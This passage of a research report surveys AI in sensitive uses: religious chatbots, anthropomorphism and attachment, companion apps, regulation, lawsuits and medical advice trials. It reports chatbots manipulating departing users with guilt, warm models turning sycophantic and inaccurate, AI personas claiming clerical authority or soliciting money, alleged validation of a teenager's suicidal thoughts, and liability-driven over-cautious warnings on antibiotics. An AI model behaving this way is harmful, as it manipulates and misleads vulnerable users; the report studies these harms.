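*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) calls this kind of silence "omissive bias" and says that earlier research, which looked for stereotypes and refusals, wouldn't reveal it. The gap is large, but it doesn't mean that models should mention religion half the time, because people can think religion is relevant to grief without wanting a chatbot to raise it, and Americans are more religious than people in many other rich countries. An unrequested suggestion to pray could also hurt someone who has left an abusive church. The researchers recommend that models learn to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A chatbot could list a religious leader among several people to talk to, or ask whether the user wants religious support.

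### Accuracy on religious law

Religious law is a good test of accuracy because many questions have an answer within a particular school. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from the four major Sunni schools, in Arabic and English. GPT-4o was the most accurate, while Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-first model backed by Qatar, were better at declining to answer when they might be wrong. Every model did worse in Arabic than in English, even though the law's foundational texts are in Arabic.

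*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests AI models on 1,200 years of Islamic legal traditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave incorrect answers less than 15% of the time. Newer models have replaced all three and may make fewer mistakes. The more worrying answers were almost correct, with errors a non-expert would struggle to notice. The models also rarely admitted ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often, but declined only 3.66% of the questions.

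Such errors can harm people who never learn of them. A Muslim who follows a mistaken ruling on inheritance may deprive a sister of her share. A local imam can also give a wrong answer, but he can ask which school of Islamic law the family follows and may already know about the sister.

### Chatbots that speak as priests, prophets or gods

Some religious chatbots are essentially search tools. Magisterium AI, made by the Catholic startup Longbeard, draws on a curated library of Church documents, and the company told The Economist that it has millions of users in 190 countries. Others play a character. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church founded in Nigeria, built one called "Apostle Stephen", according to tportal's *Što se dogodi kada umjetna inteligencija počne govoriti u ime Boga* (2026). The app Text With Jesus offers voicemail-style recorded replies from biblical figures,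 according to *Text With Jesus launches voicemail-style audio responses from biblical figures* (2026), a press release from its maker, Catloaf Software.

These products are available at any hour, and a person may find it easier to confess a shameful thought to software than to a priest she will see on Sunday. In a survey described in Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, one in three American adults considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's. However, 83% of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture.

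An AI character can claim an authority it doesn't have. In Catholic teaching only a priest can absolve sins, so a believer who confesses to an AI "priest" may wrongly think she has received absolution. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that Catholic.com introduced an AI priest and promptly stopped presenting it as a priest. An AI that claims to be Jesus is harder to question than a search tool, which matters when it asks the user for something. *Religiöse Chatbots* (Gross-Hohnacker) describes an AI Jesus that promises comfort and asks for money and personal data.

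Flattery is another problem. Ryan Beck, chief technology officer of the prayer app Pray.com, described chatbots as "generally 'yes men'" in a press report reposted in the Ismaili forum thread *INTERFAITH ISSUES*, and asked who doesn't need a little affirmation. But many religions teach that a person who has wronged someone needs to repent, and the experiments on sycophancy showed that validation can make people less willing to apologise. Waleed Kadous, who developed the Muslim chatbot Ansari, told The Economist that sycophantic models could also draw believers away from their communities and towards more individual practice.

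These are mostly isolated cases and plausible fears. They don't show how often religious chatbots mislead people, or whether users would otherwise have spoken to a cleric or to nobody.

In response to AI, the Vatican has warned against substituting human creations for God, and the Mormon church discourages sermons written by AI. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, accepts that AI can help with information and training but says "it can't actually transmit spirituality" (Anis, 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI*). Other groups, such as the church behind Apostle Stephen, would rather build their own chatbot than leave their members to use a secular one.

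### Whether a deployer may choose a faith

A deployer can make a general chatbot answer as a follower of a religion with a one-sentence instruction. *Don't Change My View* (2025) lists examples, from an instruction to answer from a believer's perspective to "Assume the beliefs of a {belief} {desc} without question", where the deployer fills in the brackets.

There is a good case for allowing this. A Jew who asks what to do about a missed fast usually wants an answer in terms of Jewish law, and a paragraph on whether God exists would not help her. People don't expect a Catholic bookshop to stock as many Buddhist books as Catholic ones. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, argues that letting people customise their models would also prevent mainstream models from reducing the variety of beliefs.

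The main objection is that a chatbot faithful to one religion may keep a doubter from hearing other views. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri argues that Christians need tools that help them find out when they are wrong, rather than tools tuned to their own views. A deployer also has to decide which version of a religion to build in, and may present a minority view as that of the whole tradition.

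Both arguments are compatible with a few limits. A deployer can choose a faith for its chatbot if it names the tradition and school, and if the chatbot truthfully answers questions about what other people believe. These limits matter most when a life is at stake. A chatbot for Jehovah's Witnesses can accurately explain that their religion forbids blood transfusions. But if it tells a bleeding patient to refuse one and ignore her relatives, like the council chatbot described earlier, it goes beyond explaining doctrine and makes a medical decision for her.

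### What developers' rules require

Anthropic's rules for its models come close to this position. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists religion among subjects on which reasonable people disagree and notes that what is appropriate may vary by region and culture. It also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes clear that it is doing so. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and the user can still ask whether it does. The same reasoning applies to the Jewish user's missed fast. It is less helpful when a sick person asks whether God is punishing her, because she may want comfort from within her faith or may be starting to doubt it.

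Deployers can give Claude a persona and change many of its defaults, but they can't have it deceive users in harmful ways or tell someone who sincerely asks that it is human. An AI priest could therefore be acceptable if it is obviously a character, but not if the deployer presents it as a human priest in a parish.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The defaults in an early version included taking an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI has since emphasised that no idea is inherently off limits and that models should answer culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. In its analysis of religious requests, the company adds that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth".

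| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed beliefs | Treat religion as a subject of reasonable disagreement | Discuss sensitive questions without promoting an agenda |
| Answers within a faith | Allowed when the context makes the framework clear | Supports helping people practise and understand their faith |
| Main gap | Detailed rules on balance concern political and social topics | An "objective" view may seem secular to believers |

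Kadous complains that both companies' documents mostly omit religion. Anthropic has consulted religious thinkers, and Chloe Lubinski, who leads its research on "wisdom traditions", told The Economist that the company avoids aligning Claude with any single tradition.

Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. An average makes little sense for many religious questions, such as whether a man must wash again when one school requires it and another doesn't. Weighting faiths by their number of followers would also leave Bahá'ís with almost no influence. The anthropologist Webb Keane objects that extracting moral principles from religions favours those whose followers see them as systems of principles and distorts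 those built more around ritual and relationships. A believer who asks what her own tradition requires will get a more useful answer from a chatbot that names the tradition and reports its disagreements than from one that averages them.

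## How human-like design creates attachment and false expectations

A first name, a warm voice and a message such as "I missed you" can be enough to make people treat a chatbot as a person. They may then expect it to care about them or keep their secrets, and some grow so attached that losing it hurts.

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Designers can encourage it with anthropomorphic cues, which are features of wording, voice or design that suggest a human-like mind, feeling or body. A model's output may also include explicit claims that the model is conscious. KT's category mostly covers such claims, so a chatbot could pass the filter and still seem like a friend.

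### Why people see a mind in a chatbot

People who watch a simple animation of moving triangles and circles describe a scene of pursuit, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations for this. One is that humans may have evolved to see other minds too readily, because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm.

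Conversation strengthens the impression that a chatbot has a mind. Until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. Some users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding. Freire and colleagues compare this reaction to seeing a face in a cloud and warn that people may have it even when they know a chatbot is software.

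| Cue | Example | What a user may wrongly expect |
|---|---|---|
| First-person feeling | "I was worried about you" | It thinks about her between conversations |
| Name and voice | "Jessie", with a soft laugh | One constant person is behind the product |
| Memory | "How did your sister's operation go?" | It cares about her sister |
| Invented experience | "I was shy at school too" | It has lived through something similar |
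| Reluctance to end a chat | "You're leaving already?" | Leaving will hurt it |

People who see a mind in a chatbot don't always trust its advice. In one study that Freire and colleagues review, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning took more of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings took slightly less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that someone can grow fond of a chatbot without trusting it on facts.

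### Five groups of risk

The same review sorts 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five overlapping groups. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Group | What can go wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A user mistakes a confident, friendly answer for expertise | Correlations between perceived intelligence and taking advice |
| Emotion | A user becomes dependent, or feels guilty about neglecting the chatbot | Trials lasting several weeks, and users' own accounts |
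| Human agency | A user hands over decisions and loses practice at making them | No direct test of whether human-like design causes this |
| Morals | People blame the software instead of the company that made it | Mostly philosophical argument |
| Institutions | A company uses a friendly persona to sell products or collect secrets | Audits of companion apps |

Researchers who read 582 posts about mental health on a forum for Replika, a companion app, found that some users thought the chatbot had needs, which they occasionally put before their own. The posts can't show how common this is, because people chose whether to write them.

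The philosopher Marchegiani, whose argument Freire and colleagues discuss, thinks such false beliefs reduce a user's autonomy. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. to avoid hurting a chatbot's feelings means to be kind, but if the chatbot has no feelings, her kindness helps nobody. A critic could reply that people often act on false beliefs and still choose freely. The argument is more convincing when a company encourages the belief and profits from it.

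### How attachment forms over four weeks

Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: staying close to someone, feeling distress when separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the rest of life. According to Harvard D3, Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard, argues that users of these companions show all four. One of the studies behind this argument had only 14 participants, so it provides little evidence of how often attachment occurs.

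*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes a much larger experiment that followed people as attachment developed. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled how hard the chatbot tried to build a relationship.

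The researchers trained a steering vector to control how personal a language model's replies were. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding the vector to those numbers makes its replies more personal, while subtracting it makes them colder. They used five settings, from −1 (formal and distant) to +1 (full of humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience). The setting held even when simulated users asked the model to change its manner, whereas a written instruction did not.

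The researchers randomly assigned the settings, the conversation topic (personal problems or British politics), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking models with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
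| How helpful it was | No reliable difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Participants gradually tired of the friendly models and warmed to the cold ones. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People wanted the conversations more even though they got less from them and felt less understood over time. In a human friendship, closeness usually deepens even as excitement fades.

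At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people talked to it only once, and 28% of them chose to say goodbye. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the two experiments, so the difference doesn't prove that a month of use caused the extra goodbyes. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The coldest chatbot received many goodbyes too, and overall the friendly models didn't receive reliably more than the cold ones.

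About 23% of the daily users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The team expressed the effect of friendliness on this pattern as the number needed to harm:

**number needed to harm = 1 ÷ difference in risk**

The pattern was about 5 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking models, or roughly one extra case for every 20 users. That would be a lot of people on a service with millions of users, although the pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

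A month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a friendly model, but the effect shrank over time. People who discussed personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that this gap arose because talking about politics helped, not because talking about problems hurt.

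Memory made little difference. People thought the friendly models knew them better even when those models had no record of earlier conversations, so warmth alone may create much of that impression.

Attachment was strongest at +0.5, because the warmest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that friendliness rose each year, with the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. A developer that picks the version people prefer after one chat will overestimate how much those people will like it a month later. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) draws a similar lesson about training on short-term preferences.

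### Loneliness and the OpenAI–MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that loneliness fell very slightly over the month and that people socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT, because every participant used it and a holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

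Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But participants partly chose how long to chat, and someone going through a bad month may see friends less and talk to a chatbot more without either causing the other.

The researchers randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally expressive one. Users of the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and less dependent (by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5), which suggests that human-like cues do not always increase dependence. These advantages disappeared with heavier use. People who discussed set personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic,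 and these differences also faded with heavier use.

An expressive voice could still be harmful despite this result, because Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for time spent. People used the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so the adjustment would remove from the figures any harm the voice does by keeping people talking longer.

Text wasn't clearly less human-like than voice either. ChatGPT expressed empathy in about 47% of its typed messages, 43% of its messages in the expressive voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice. If warm wording matters more than sound, the trial fits Kirk and colleagues' results fairly well.

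### How warmth can reduce accuracy

Friendliness can also make a model's answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote AI replies from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories.

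| What the user's message contained | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response". The original models were wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the test. The abstract says error rates were 10–30 percentage points higher in the warm models, but the averages in the table are a better guide to the typical effect.

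To check whether the warmth itself was responsible, the team trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. All but one small warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer that ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

A deployer can make a model less reliable by instructing it to be warm, without any training. The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that, in two models, such instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training, but raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

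This is probably because people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector had a similar side effect. As they turned it up from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%.

These models are now old, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't try to train for warmth and accuracy together, so a developer might be able to achieve both. Until someone shows that this is possible, the extra errors are a particular worry in products for lonely or distressed people, who are the most likely to mention that they're sad.

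### Apps that make it hard to leave

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so their owners benefit when people stay longer. Users often say that they're about to leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them. On three chatbot services, 12–23% of conversations included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. In Harvard University's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas calls farewells "emotionally sensitive events" because a person who wants to leave also wants to be polite.

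De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. PolyBuzz responded with emotional pressure 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37% across the five. Flourish, a wellness app, never did.

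The team then measured how people react. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
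| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 |

People who kept talking after a chatbot's manipulative reply did so out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In 250 such conversations, about 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

An extra minute is a small harm. The participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt had no measurable effect on them, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The tactics could also backfire on the companies, since people who saw them were more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others.

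De Freitas and colleagues can't tell from outside whether the companies intended this behaviour. A model trained on romantic fiction might beg a user to stay without anyone planning it. That would still be manipulation under the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues described earlier. Flourish's record suggests that a company can avoid such behaviour.

### Relief, convenience and sudden loss

Many people benefit from AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that, in a sample of about 4.5 million conversations, people seeking support or company tended to sound slightly more positive by the end, though most often their tone did not change. Large swings in either direction were uncommon.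 The analysis measured only the tone of people's messages within a conversation, so it does not show how they felt afterward.

A human-like interface can also be easier to use. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who asks her smart speaker each morning about the weather and what to wear, and asks her phone's assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. Someone who struggles with small text and menus may find a voice assistant far more useful than a website.

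These benefits depend on a product that its owner can change at any time. Princeton CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI* quotes a user who wrote "I lost my only friend overnight" when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The Spanish research institute INGENIO describes people whose AI relationships ended because a model was updated or a character was deleted. They compared the experience to a romantic break-up, and some saved their chats the way others keep love letters.

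Removing a harmful AI companion can therefore also harm the users attached to it. A company could reduce that harm by giving notice, letting people export their conversations and offering human support to anyone in distress. This isn't a reason to keep an unsafe product running, but a company that encourages attachment to its product should plan for how it will shut the product down.

### What the laws require

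China, California and the European Union now all require some chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, but they differ in what else they regulate.

| | China | California (SB 243) | EU (AI Act, Article 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Covers | Services offering sustained emotional interaction | Companion chatbots | AI systems that interact directly with people |
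| Disclosure | Required, with extra reminders for users who seem dependent | Required if a reasonable person could think the chatbot is human | Required unless it is obvious |
| Long sessions | Reminder after two hours | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule |
| Risk of self-harm | Provider must intervene in a crisis | Operator must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services | No rule in this article |
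| Minors | No virtual romantic partners or relatives | Limits on sexual content | No separate rule in this article |

China's measures go furthest, forbidding providers from aiming to replace human contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the restrictions for children. In a Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

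Some companies responded by removing features. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew agents that users had created before the rules took effect. A law meant to reduce dependence may have caused some of the sudden losses described above.

California lets people sue the operator if a violation injures them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' access to AI companions. He argued that the state couldn't prepare young people for a future with AI by keeping them away from it.

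Most people in a UK survey by the AI Security Institute wanted AI to disclose that it isn't human, although many were happy for it to talk in a human-like way. But disclosure corrects only a false belief about what the user is talking to. The Bennett School (2025) quotes a person in a relationship with an AI companion who knows it is software but doesn't doubt "the reality of my relationship with her". Kirk and colleagues' participants also knew that they were talking to AI, but many still became attached.

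Time limits have a similar weakness. Those participants spent 5–10 minutes a day with the chatbot, so neither a two-hour nor a three-hour reminder would have appeared. Rules aimed only at companion apps may also miss many users. Before the experiment, 68% of the participants had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but only 5% had used an AI product designed for companionship. A rule against pressuring people who say goodbye would be easier to check, because an inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

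### Lawsuits over minors and self-harm

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones. By then, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

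The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November, some concerning adults.

A settlement leaves open whether a chatbot caused a death. Many things usually contribute to a suicide, and a vulnerable teenager may seek out a chatbot because he is already in distress. The experiments can't answer the question either, because Kirk and colleagues studied the general population. They point to reports of mental health crises as a sign that some people face dangers that an average wouldn't reveal. A company can still be at fault for failing to respond properly when a user says he is in danger, whatever caused his distress.

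### Whether a model should deny having a mind

A developer could try to prevent false expectations by training its model to deny any inner life, but that denial may itself claim more than anyone knows. Freire and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't justify crediting AI systems with a human-like mind, but they leave open whether a machine could have a very different kind of mind.

Two leading American developers avoid flatly denying that their models are conscious. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the question as unresolved, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not make confident claims either way.

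An attached user who is told that nobody knows whether AI is conscious may conclude that it is. Using a relationship-seeking model for a month made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, though it gave them no new evidence about consciousness. A company could also exploit the uncertainty by having an AI companion hint that it suffers when its user cancels a subscription.

A model can avoid this by separating what people know from what they don't. "I missed you" is false on almost any view, because the model does nothing for that user between conversations and so can't be waiting for her. It is harder to know whether the model has any experience while producing an answer, so it can truthfully express doubt about that.

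Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Freire and colleagues share the concern that companies could blame their software for harm that people caused. This is a good reason to keep developers and deployers liable for their chatbots, but it doesn't show that a machine can't have experiences. Dog owners, for example, are responsible when their dogs bite someone, even though dogs can suffer.

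## Where AI advice or decisions carry high stakes

Sensitive uses of AI include advising people about their own health, legal position or money, such as when a tenant asks a chatbot how to respond to an eviction notice. They also include cases where an organisation uses AI to decide something about a person, such as whether she gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a visit from the police. For example, an employer might use software to score her job application.

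| | Advice to a person | Decision about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Usually the user or someone she cares for | Someone who may never have used the system |
| Chance to object | She can question the answer, check it or ignore it | She may not know that software scored her |
| Who is responsible | The developer or deployer, though the user chose to act | The organisation that decided, and perhaps its software supplier |

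KT's sensitive-use category covers only advice, while laws on high-risk AI mostly concern decisions.

Some decisions are easier to challenge than others. US lenders must tell people specific reasons for refusing them credit, so applicants can spot mistakes in their files. Rejected job applicants often get only a one-line email. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to the thief. He could hardly have challenged the match before his arrest because he didn't know about it.

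### General information and personal recommendations

Many professions distinguish basic knowledge from advice, as KT does. In Britain, explaining how pensions work is guidance, while recommending a pension to a particular customer is regulated advice.

It is hard to keep a conversation to general information and out of personal advice. Suppose a man asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and a chatbot replies that most adults can take it for a few days. He then mentions that he is 71, takes ramipril and a water tablet for his blood pressure, and has a sore knee. Taking ibuprofen with those two drugs can damage his kidneys. Any useful reply now has to be about him, because a chatbot that sticks to general information would leave out that risk, which is the most important fact.

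Models partly handle high-stakes questions by adjusting their answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) describes an audit that tested 41 models on 19 mental-health cases, presenting the same clinical facts as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else hedged, simplified advice. This may protect some people, but a chatbot can't check who is asking, so a patient can get the fuller answer by claiming to be a doctor.

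People also act on AI advice. In a British trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), 75% of participants who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships later reported following its advice.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help the public judge symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine.

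When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

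The transcripts suggest that information was lost at two points. First, users left out relevant details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations.

Participants then struggled to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had listed everything the model suggested.

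Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The team repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions also poorly predicted how real people would do. A developer therefore can't find this problem without testing real users.

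The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe her symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The data are from August to October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. But even a better model can't use a symptom that the user doesn't mention, unless it prompts the user for it.

### Whether newer systems do better

Doctors ask patients questions because the answers often help them reach the right diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

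Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a chatbot diagnoses symptoms more accurately when it interviews the user. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead, and the other four drew out more information before listing possible diagnoses. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard ones that medical students learn.

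Doctors then assessed 517 cases in which the user had reported a clinician's diagnosis. The AI's five best guesses were more likely to include that diagnosis than those of doctors who had read the same conversation (odds ratio 2.56). This is impressive for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old when the study ended in April 2026. But the doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions.

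The study shows that an interview can reduce the first loss of information seen in the Oxford trial. It provides less evidence about the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses but did not assess what the user understood or did next.

Other recent results are also favourable but have similar gaps. Google researchers offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, 2026). People who used a version designed for the task more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used a basic chatbot. They answered a survey straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether their appointments went better. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors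 watched every conversation in a hospital trial and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial had only 98 patients and no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a rare but serious failure.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In a test published that February, it failed to send people to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies (Catherman, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to send patients to the emergency room*). OpenAI objected that the test scored a single response, whereas people normally answer follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026).

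The objection has some force. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran the cases on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the required form of the answer while keeping the medical facts the same. The format affected the measured failure rate. The original emergency figure also came from 64 responses about four cases. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, although it is good evidence that the product could miss them.

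None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model. The nearest equivalent seems to be Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial of 6,360 people that compared DeepSeek with a search engine. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have appeared.

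### How cautious advice changes treatment

Medical chatbots can change what happens to patients even when they make no errors. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment.

The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues link this to developers' fear of legal liability. A company could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

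Treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If access affected only those who used it, it lowered their prescription rate by about 27 percentage points (4.6 ÷ 0.17).

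That is a very large change for a conversation before an appointment to produce. It applies to people who chose to use the chatbot, and others might have reacted differently. The effects appeared mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. Many doctors overprescribe antibiotics, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been useful. Total spending didn't change, and there was no sign of worse health in the short term. However, patients with access reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice. A developer that protects itself by making its model more cautious also influences how a hospital treats patients.

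### Legal and financial advice

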